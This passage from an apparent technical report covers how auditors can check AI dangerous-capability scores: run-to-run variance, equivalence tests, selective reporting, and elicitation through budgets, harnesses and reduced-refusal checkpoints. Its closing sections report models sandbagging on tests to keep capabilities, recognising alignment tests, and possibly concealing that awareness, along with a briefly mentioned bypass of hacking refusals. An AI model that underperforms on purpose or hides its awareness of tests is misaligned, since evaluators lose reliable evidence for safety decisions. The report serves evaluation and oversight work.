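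Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for where two runs of the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median first difference came at the fifth token with the usual temperature and at the 56th with temperature zero. That difference can affect the rest of the run, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, the text determines the next command, and the command's result becomes part of the model's input.

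For example, in two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change a component of Django, a tool for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

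Most early differences don't end this way. If they did, total scores would vary much more. Still, Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier, and some results fit that. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents trade in a simulated marketplace, 35.2% of the variation in final scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same model.

### What several attempts reveal about one score

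A model that always solves the same 34 of 100 exercises scores 34% every time. A model with a 34% chance of solving each exercise also averages 34%, but its score has a standard deviation of almost 5 points, and with five tries at each exercise it would solve about 87% of them. The auditor can't tell which of these models was tested from the developer's file, because it records only one attempt per exercise.

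Two measures separate them. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both are the ordinary average score. If an evaluator has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

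The brackets give the number of ways to choose k attempts. Ten attempts give 45 possible pairs. If 4 of the attempts succeed, 15 pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 30/45, or 67%. Six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks.

For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With five attempts per task, the model never solved about 47% of the tasks, always solved 15.5%, and had mixed results on the remaining 37%. It would fall well below a 50% threshold with one attempt and just above it with five. The right figure depends on the danger being assessed. A single-attempt score understates the risk from a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked and try again.

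Better models still seem to be inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

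Mustahsan and colleagues used another measure, the intraclass correlation, from medical and psychological testing. Test results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the agent is inconsistent on the same question. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that lies between questions, so a value of 1 means repeated attempts at a question always agree. They made 64 attempts at each of 165 questions in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and at 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. Values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

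The lowest correlation was GPT-4o's on GAIA's hardest 26 questions, where it got 6.6% right and about 70% of the variance lay between repeated attempts at the same question. GPT-5 got 44.2% right, with a correlation of 0.629. A higher correlation doesn't mean that a rerun would come closer to the original score, although Mustahsan and colleagues take it as a sign of a more dependable result. Their variances imply that GPT-5's score on these questions would have a standard deviation of about 6 points from run to run, against about 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's correlation is low largely because the model failed nearly every question, which left little variance between questions. The standard deviation is more useful than the correlation for checking a recorded score.

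### The same job 52 times

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines one task in depth, whereas a benchmark score averages over many. A coding agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and had to improve it. The researchers then scored the new program on a million flights that the agent had never seen, by the probability that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The study covers 584 runs. In the central 312, three agents were each paired with two open-weight models, and each of the six pairings did the task 52 times.

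The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Scoring error was about 0.0005, so it explains little of this variation. The models ran on hosted services that may have changed during the study, so the standard deviation includes the effects of any such changes.

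*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. One configuration led another by 0.054, largely because of one task. After three new runs of each, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task had disappeared.

Rare behaviour matters more to an auditor than rankings of coding agents. In 10 of the 312 flight runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the agent's program broke the rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. An auditor who reran the job once would probably see no violation, since they occurred in only about one run in 31. A single rerun can also miss legitimate success. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 made a large improvement on one scientific problem only when it found a non-obvious way to restate the training goal, which it did in two of four runs. If the original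 run and the rerun both scored low, the agent could have missed the restatement both times.

### How much of this applies to dangerous-capability tests

Much of this evidence comes from open-weight models and coding tasks. The smaller experiments on frontier models have mixed results. Scores have little room to vary when a model can already do nearly everything on a test. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did 50 computer-use tasks five times and averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It got full credit on 42 tasks in every run and never on six, so only two varied between full credit and partial or no credit.

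*EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a web-programming test three times with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the variation between runs differs a lot even among models from one company. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents each did three rounds of tasks that involved making programs faster. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, while an agent's result on a single task typically varied by 7 to 13 points.

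None of these experiments repeated a dangerous-capability test of a frontier model, and results from such tests may vary more or less than results from coding tests. A model might refuse a hacking exercise in one run and attempt it in the next, which would add variation that ordinary coding tasks largely lack. Tests that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work need new participants each time, and differences between participants can also change the results. An auditor may also repeat a test months later on different machines, whereas Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka finished all their runs within five days.

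The missing measurement would not be difficult to make, at least for hacking. The Cybench test that Dubois and colleagues described already included repeated attempts at every exercise, so a developer with similar records could publish the spread of results without running the model again.

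## How close a rerun must come to confirm a recorded score

Suppose the auditor reruns the hacking test that originally scored 34% once and gets 37%. The three-point difference could be chance, or something could have held the original score down. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how much the score varies between runs of the same setup. The auditor must also set a tolerance, the largest gap that will count as agreement, before seeing the new result.

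### Which variation counts when the tasks are the same

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts standard statistical methods to language-model evaluations and splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since a different set of 100 exercises might have been easier or harder. The other comes from the model, which can solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next.

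A rerun uses the same 100 exercises, so the first part cancels out. An exercise that was hard in the original run is equally hard in the rerun. Only the variation between runs is left. If the model has a chance pᵢ of solving exercise i, and there are n exercises, the variance of one run's score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

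Each attempt scores 0 or 1 and has variance p(1 − p), where p is its chance of success. This variance is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain. The variances of independent attempts add up, and dividing the total score by the number of attempts, n, divides its variance by n². The usual binomial variance treats every exercise as equally hard, and it equals the variance calculated this way only if that is true.

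In the 34% case, the standard deviation of the score is 4.7 points if the model has the same chance of solving each exercise, and zero if it always solves the same 34. If it always solves 15 exercises, never solves 47 and has an even chance on the other 38, the average is still 34%, but the standard deviation is 3.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found a mix close to this for one coding agent.

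*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, shows that the usual error bars are too wide for benchmark accuracy. An auditor who uses them to check a recorded score will accept too large a gap between that score and the rerun.

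The wider error bars are right for a claim about hacking exercises in general, and for a score of 34 out of 100 they run from about 25% to 43%. They may need to be wider still if several exercises share one virtual computer, because a model tends to pass or fail related exercises together. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

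The formula for run-to-run variance also requires the randomness to act separately on each question (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). A slow server that delays every exercise in one run would break that condition, and scores would then vary more than the formula predicts.

### One recorded run against one rerun, or many

Take a standard deviation of 1.5 points for a single run, the typical figure in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. If the developer recorded a runs and the auditor makes b reruns, chance alone will keep the gap between the two averages inside this band 95% of the time:

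$$\pm\,1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

The 1.5 points are for 500 tasks, so the table also gives the band for 3.35 points, the equivalent for 100 exercises.

| Recorded runs | Reruns | Band if σ = 1.5 points | Band if σ = 3.35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±4.2 | ±9.3 |
| 1 | 5 | ±3.2 | ±7.2 |
| 1 | Unlimited | ±2.9 | ±6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | ±1.3 | ±2.9 |

On either assumption, a single rerun at 37% gives no reason to doubt the 34%. Five reruns narrow the band a little, but more reruns soon stop helping because the developer recorded only one run, and the auditor can't average out the chance variation in that run. Leaving aside the cost of extra runs, the easiest improvement would be for developers to record several runs.

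The bands are based on the assumptions that scores are roughly normally distributed and that the auditor knows their standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues checked for normality in their twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, and eleven passed, although ten runs each is a weak test. Jarmak warns against borrowing the standard deviation from another evaluation, because it depends on the combination of model, tasks and evaluation software.

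The best way to measure run-to-run variance is from the results on individual tasks. Wang simulated five attempts at each of 100 questions, with every attempt decided by a coin toss, and estimated the variance first from the five total scores and then from the results on individual questions. The estimate from total scores was far less stable, with a variance about 500 times that of the estimate from individual questions.

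Even one recorded run and one rerun give some information about how much their scores might differ by chance, provided that the log has a result for each exercise. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether making a model cheaper to run had made it less accurate. They compared the two versions question by question and counted flips, the questions that only one version got right. If the versions are equally accurate, the variance of the gap between their scores is the share of questions that flipped, divided by the number of questions.

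Suppose the auditor reruns 100 exercises and solves 8 that the original run failed, but fails 5 that the original solved. The score rises from 34% to 37%. With 13 changed results, or flips, the standard deviation of the gap between the scores is √13 / 100, or 3.6 points. Kübler and colleagues test whether the flips favor one direction. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, at least 8 of 13 would go upward 29% of the time, so this rerun is weak evidence that the original score was too low. If 12 of the 13 had gone upward, the rerun score would be 45%, and the probability of at least that many upward flips would be about 0.2%.

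Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, since running them uses resources without helping to detect a difference. That advice is riskier in an audit, because a broken tool could be hiding successes on questions the model seems never to solve.

### Why "no significant difference" does not confirm the record

A rerun that falls outside the band is evidence against the recorded score, but one that falls inside it may provide very little evidence for the score. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the auditor's setup scores 3 points higher on average than the developer's, the gap between one run from each would still fall inside the band about 71% of the time. An auditor who does fewer runs also gets a wider band, which makes the recorded score easier to confirm.

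An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains, the test starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. In practice the auditor draws a 90% interval around the observed gap d and checks that all of it lies within the tolerance m:

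$$|d| + 1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}} < m$$

Suppose the tolerance is 3 points and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run on each side, the allowance for this variation is 3.5 points, which exceeds the tolerance, so the auditor can't confirm the record even if the two scores are identical. With ten runs on each side, the allowance falls to 1.1 points, and the auditor can confirm the record if the averages differ by less than about 1.9 points. If the developer recorded one run, the auditor can confirm it only if the recorded score is within about half a point of the rerun average, even with unlimited reruns.

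For 100 exercises with a standard deviation of 3.35 points, the auditor cannot confirm the score at this tolerance because it was recorded from a single run. The term stays at or above 5.5 points no matter how many times the auditor reruns the test.

The reruns can therefore confirm the record, contradict it, or be too few to tell. Auditors may be reluctant to report an inconclusive result after paying for a rerun, but Jarmak built one evaluation tool that returns an error in this case instead of a verdict. An auditor can also report the smallest tolerance the data would support, which at least tells the reader how closely the audit checked the score. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for its own results. For a record of 34% and one rerun at 37%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the smallest supported tolerance is 6.5 points.

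A statistically significant difference can also be small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models puzzles in English and Korean and set a tolerance of 10 points between the languages. Four models showed statistically significant differences, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all four passed the equivalence test. With enough runs, an auditor will find a real difference between almost any two setups, and the tolerance determines whether it matters.

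Published claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None set a numerical tolerance in advance or released the question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on. Those results matter because equal totals can hide large differences. In a wider set of comparisons, both models had identical accuracy in 145 cases, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

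### Setting the tolerance

The auditor has to choose the tolerance before the rerun, because almost any gap can look acceptable afterwards. *PRISM* (2026) used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the main results were in. Every interval fell inside the margin, but the paper still labels the test exploratory because the margin was chosen late.

The size of the tolerance also needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. For an audit of a safety decision, the distance between the recorded score and the threshold is a better basis. If the recorded score is 34% and the threshold is 50%, the distance is 16 points, so an error of 3 points would not have changed the decision. If the recorded score is 47%, the same error could have changed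 it, so the tolerance has to be smaller than 3 points.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions or runs needed, because that number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. For one widely used knowledge test, Singh calculates that showing two models to be equivalent takes 962 questions at a tolerance of 3 points, 2,164 at 2 points and 8,656 at 1 point.

If the auditor mainly wants to know whether the score is above or below the threshold, it is often easier to compare the reruns directly with the threshold. With a standard deviation of 3.35 points, one rerun at 34% has an upper limit of about 39.5%, well below 50%. One rerun at 47% has an upper limit of 52.5%, and bringing that limit below 50% would take four reruns averaging 47%. This check doesn't depend on the developer's score, but it doesn't show how the model would score with a better harness.

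Checking that the model is still below the threshold shouldn't replace checking the recorded score. If reruns of the test recorded at 34% averaged 45%, the model would still be below the threshold, but the developer's file would clearly not describe what happened. The auditor would then have to ask what else in the file was wrong.

Before starting, the auditor should also work out how small a difference the planned runs could detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs needed, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 9 runs on each side, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 36. With the standard deviation of 3.35 points assumed for 100 exercises, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 45 runs on each side.

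Sampling more answers per question helps more in an audit than in a comparison of two models. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Part of the remaining 7.5 points arises because different questions are hard for the two models. An audit compares a model with itself, so that part disappears, and the same formula gives a reduction from about 11.5 to 3.6 points.

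An auditor who reruns many evaluations should expect some false alarms. With 95% bands and 20 accurate records, about one will fall outside its band by chance. *PRISM* uses 98% intervals instead of 90% because it tests five claims at once, and an auditor could widen the bands in a similar way.

A tolerance of this kind does not cover changes in procedure. Singh scored the same set of one model's answers to school maths problems with two different rules for extracting the final answer from the text. Accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. The auditor should resolve differences in procedure before comparing scores, and should not widen the tolerance to allow for them.

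### When the developer chose which run to report

The calculations so far assume that the recorded run was not selected for its score. If a developer ran the test ten times and reported the highest score, that score would be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is about 2.3 points too high, and a single rerun would usually score lower.

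*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how much reporting the best of several runs raises a score, using ordinary machine-learning models on 1,965 datasets. For random forests, which involve chance, reporting the best of five runs raised a common accuracy measure (where 1 is perfect) by 0.012, and the best of 100 runs raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gives the same answer every time, so picking the best run gained nothing. In the flight-delay study of coding agents by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the best of three rule-abiding attempts typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Picking the best attempt is a good way to get a better program, but its score overstates what one attempt will usually achieve.

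Selection can happen without intent to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that developers of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, mostly reported scores above the median for a range of plausible prompts. The paper points out that a developer may have reported the prompt that worked best during development. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse and recommend choosing the setup on one set of questions and measuring its performance on another.

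A developer whose model must stay below a safety threshold may be tempted to report a low run. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model averages 52% on the 100 hacking exercises, with a standard deviation of 3.35 points. A single run would score below 50% about 23% of the time. If the developer makes ten runs, at least one will score below 50% about 92% of the time, and the log of that run will be genuine.

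Reruns are bad at detecting that a recorded score was the lowest of ten runs. The lowest of ten lies on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, but the 95% band around a single recorded run extends at least 1.96 standard deviations on either side. Even with unlimited reruns, the difference test would miss the selection about 78% of the time. Such a record would often fail the equivalence test, but so would many honestly recorded single runs.

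A complete list of the runs the developer started, including abandoned ones, would be better evidence, especially if the developer had committed in advance to averaging all of them. Without such a list, the auditor can look for a pattern across evaluations. If a developer recorded one run for each of eight tests without selecting runs by their scores, each recorded score should be about as likely to fall above the rerun average as below it. The probability of all eight falling below by chance would be about 1 in 256.

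## Experiments that change the elicitation

The tolerances worked out so far apply only if the auditor's setup matches the developer's. A different setup can change a score much more than chance does. In the 34% case, the developer gave the model 2 million tokens and one attempt at each exercise. Someone using the same model to attack a real network would choose the token budget, number of attempts, tools and prompts, and would have no reason to copy the developer's.

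Evaluators have several levers for drawing out more of a model's ability:

| Lever | What the evaluator changes | Why the score can rise |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Lets each attempt run longer | The model can try more routes and recover from mistakes |
| Number of attempts | Starts the task afresh several times, or accepts several answers | One success may be enough |
| Tools | Adds software, such as a network scanner | The model can take steps that were closed to it before |
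| Context compaction | Replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary | The model keeps track of its work when the transcript grows too long for it to read at once |
| Prompt design | Rewrites the instructions, often after studying failures | The model misreads fewer tasks and gives up less often |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, for example on similar tasks | Training can bring out skills that prompts leave unused |
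| Removal of refusals | Uses a version of the model that declines less | The model attempts tasks that it would otherwise turn down |

Fine-tuning is the hardest of these methods for an outsider to use, because it requires the weights or special access to the developer's systems. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to look for dangerous capabilities before release. Most published measurements concern budgets, numbers of attempts and harnesses.

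### What a larger budget adds

UK AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI reports that raising the budget on UK AISI's cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget.

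The 59% appears to be a relative gain. A rise of 59 percentage points on a 32-step attack would mean about 19 more steps, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, averaged only 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 was the model that gained 59%, it went from about 10 steps to 16, a gain of 19 percentage points. That is still large, but an auditor who read the 59% as percentage points would expect three times as much improvement from a bigger budget.

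The average also leaves out the most worrying finding. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who stopped at 10 million would have accurately recorded that its model never took over the network, and an auditor who reran the test with the same limit would have got the same result.

Shorter exercises show a similar pattern. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with Irregular, a security company. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. To show how this could affect a safety decision, the institute imagines a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens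 and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model that scored 34% with 2 million tokens would reach the 50% threshold at about 16 million. Another model on another test could have a much flatter curve, so the auditor would have to measure the slope.

Part of that measurement needs no access to the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies smaller budgets to finished transcripts, counting an attempt as a success only if it succeeded before the cut-off. An auditor could do the same with the developer's 100 transcripts. Suppose 10 of the 34 successes came after the first 1.5 million tokens. The score would have risen from 24% to 34% in the last quarter of the budget, and would probably have kept rising with a larger budget. If every success came within the first half million tokens, the limit was probably less important, though a few long exercises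 might still need far more. This method can't show what happens above the recorded limit, and a model told it has fewer tokens may also work differently.

Larger token budgets don't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than evaluators normally allow, using the same simple harness throughout and ten attempts at each task. The gains below are averages over the six models, in percentage points.

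| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

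The two software tests start from generous budgets, which may be why the extra tokens added little. HealthBench does not, and its flat result suggests that more time does little for a model that cannot check its answer. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from 71 hacking exercises, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Defensive security work may differ from attack, since in one defensive test in *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than several lower-scoring runs.

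Newer models tend to make better use of a large token budget, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model can be too low for this year's. UK AISI estimates the most capable models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, at about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would have shown the greatest ability.

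Many published results don't state their token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave none. Without knowing the budget, an auditor can't repeat the test faithfully or judge how weak it was.

### More attempts, more answers

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a UK AISI result on one set of expert-level hacking tasks. The model solved 66.7% of them on a single attempt, and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. OpenAI's own tests in the same document also differ in how they score repeated attempts. A cyber-range scenario counts as passed if one of 16 trials succeeds, while a test on known flaws in web applications averages three attempts. An auditor who missed that difference could get a much lower score on the cyber range even if OpenAI's result was correct.

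An evaluator can also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 and counted the task as solved if any of them was right. This raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points over the first answer alone, depending on the test. They also varied the feedback after each answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 9.3 points when the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and 25.2 points when it was told whether the answer was right.

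Software that indicates when the model is right can make a test too generous. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may not find out for weeks which of several suggestions was correct. If the auditor's score is higher only because of this feedback, the developer could fairly object that no real user has that help.

Spreading a fixed budget over more attempts has mixed effects. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten shorter attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the share solved rose by less than 3 percentage points, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt.

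### Changing the harness

A long hacking attempt soon produces more text than a model can read at once. If the harness drops the oldest part, the model may lose a password it found earlier and search for it again. Compaction keeps the password in a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness uses compaction, and concluded that leaving it out would under-elicit some models. It published the comparison as a chart without discussing the size of the gap, so the finding mainly establishes the direction of the effect. UK AISI used compaction so that models could use 50 million tokens. An auditor who raises the token budget without adding compaction might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

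The clearest published example of a weak harness comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents on shared tests, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest version with a harness called CORE-Agent. The project's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports a score of 42.2%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better with a harness built on Anthropic's coding tool. The team confirmed this in three days.

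The page for the new harness, *Claude Code*, lists 77.8% for the same model, a gain of 35.6 points, and the new run cost about half as much. The team also found correct answers that the scorer had rejected, and *CORE-Bench Hard* notes that fixing the scoring by hand made the improvement larger. The project then declared the benchmark solved. If an auditor had rerun the original test ten times, the average would probably have stayed near 42%, and the auditor would have become more confident in a score that was about half of what the model could achieve.

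Most harness changes have a smaller effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate harnesses generally help strong models less. On SWE-bench Verified, they beat a simple harness by 9.6 to 13.6 points with weaker models and by less with stronger ones.

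In February, METR (2026) found no clear advantage in using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex instead of its own general-purpose harnesses on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat its harness in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the time-horizon estimate. Both products are designed for a person who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present.

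OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, because people are likely to use its models that way. METR's result suggests treating Codex as one candidate among several. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that no harness led consistently on its hardest tasks, and that which harness did better depended on the model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a harness that exposed a hidden ability in one model will do the same for another.

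### Why a higher score counts for more than a lower one

Suppose the auditor builds a better harness, and the checkpoint that scored 34 now solves 60 of the 100 exercises. If the successes are genuine, the developer under-elicited the model. The auditor has to check them before relying on the result, because a stronger setup also gives the model more chances to find leaked answers or trick the scorer. In its harness comparison, METR used an AI scanner to look for cheating, and people then reviewed the flagged runs.

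Now suppose the auditor's setup solves only 20. The model may be less capable than the record suggests, but the auditor may also have written poor prompts, run out of tokens or connected the harness badly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. METR, which has years of practice, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers from the new harnesses because of extra spaces or line breaks. It noticed the error by reading transcripts from tasks where the new harness did much worse than the old one.

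Outside auditors are more exposed to this problem because they usually have less time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that limited access and time make it easier to miss a dangerous capability. With more time, evaluators can design their own methods, find bugs and rerun tests.

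In a faithful rerun, a low score outside the tolerance probably means that something is wrong with either the record or the auditor's installation. When the auditor has changed the setup, a low score is weak evidence about the model unless something shows that the new setup works. The auditor can test the new harness by running it on another model whose score is already known, or by checking whether the developer's model still solves the exercises it solved in the original run. If the model fails many of those, the harness needs repair before anyone draws conclusions from the total score.

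### Refusals, deliberate failure and recognition of tests

Some elicitation work deals with the model's own behaviour, such as refusing questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. On the questions they answered, both models outscored the new model that SecureBio was testing. SecureBio therefore reports "refusal-corrected" scores alongside the ordinary ones. The correction assumes that a model would do about as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, which may be wrong because the most dangerous questions may also be the hardest.

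A version of the model that refuses less allows a more direct test. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a checkpoint close to the launch version and another with reduced refusals. The second checkpoint has different weights, so a test on it doesn't repeat a result recorded on the first, but that test may be a better guide to what an attacker could do. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find one method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version.

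A model can also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes did this during tests to keep capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where the model understood that a high score might lead the developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. In the main test, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly.

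The model's reasoning, which Apollo also examined, makes that result less reassuring. In 52% of the samples that gave the model a reason to fail, it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test of its alignment. In some of these, it explicitly identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The figure was 0% in otherwise comparable samples without that reason. Apollo's result therefore can't show whether the model answered honestly because it always would or because it realised that someone was checking.

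For an auditor, the 0% is reassuring about ordinary capability tests, since the signs appeared only when the prompt contained an obvious temptation. But a rerun under unfamiliar conditions could still change the model's behavior, because the auditor's prompts or computer names might look more like real use, or more like an inspection, than the developer's did. The two scores could then differ even though the model's ability hasn't changed. A faithful rerun keeps the original cues, so it can't show whether the score depends on them. To find out, the auditor could run the same tasks with and without those cues, much as Apollo compared samples with and without a reason to fail.

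The auditor would need the model's reasoning to interpret the answer, and even that may become less useful. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned less often that it was being tested, and that Apollo warned against treating this as a clear improvement. The model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might be harder to see. METR (2026) reported that the same model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

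### Repeating the recorded setup or using the strongest one

If an auditor repeats a test exactly as documented, any gap between the two scores is easier to explain. If the auditor changes the harness, budget and prompts together and gets a score 20 points higher, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from an error in the record. Fixed setups also allow fair comparisons between models. UK AISI has tracked hacking ability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, while acknowledging that the limit could understate what models can do. An exact rerun also excludes tools released after the decision. This is harder with a new setup, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* notes that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day.

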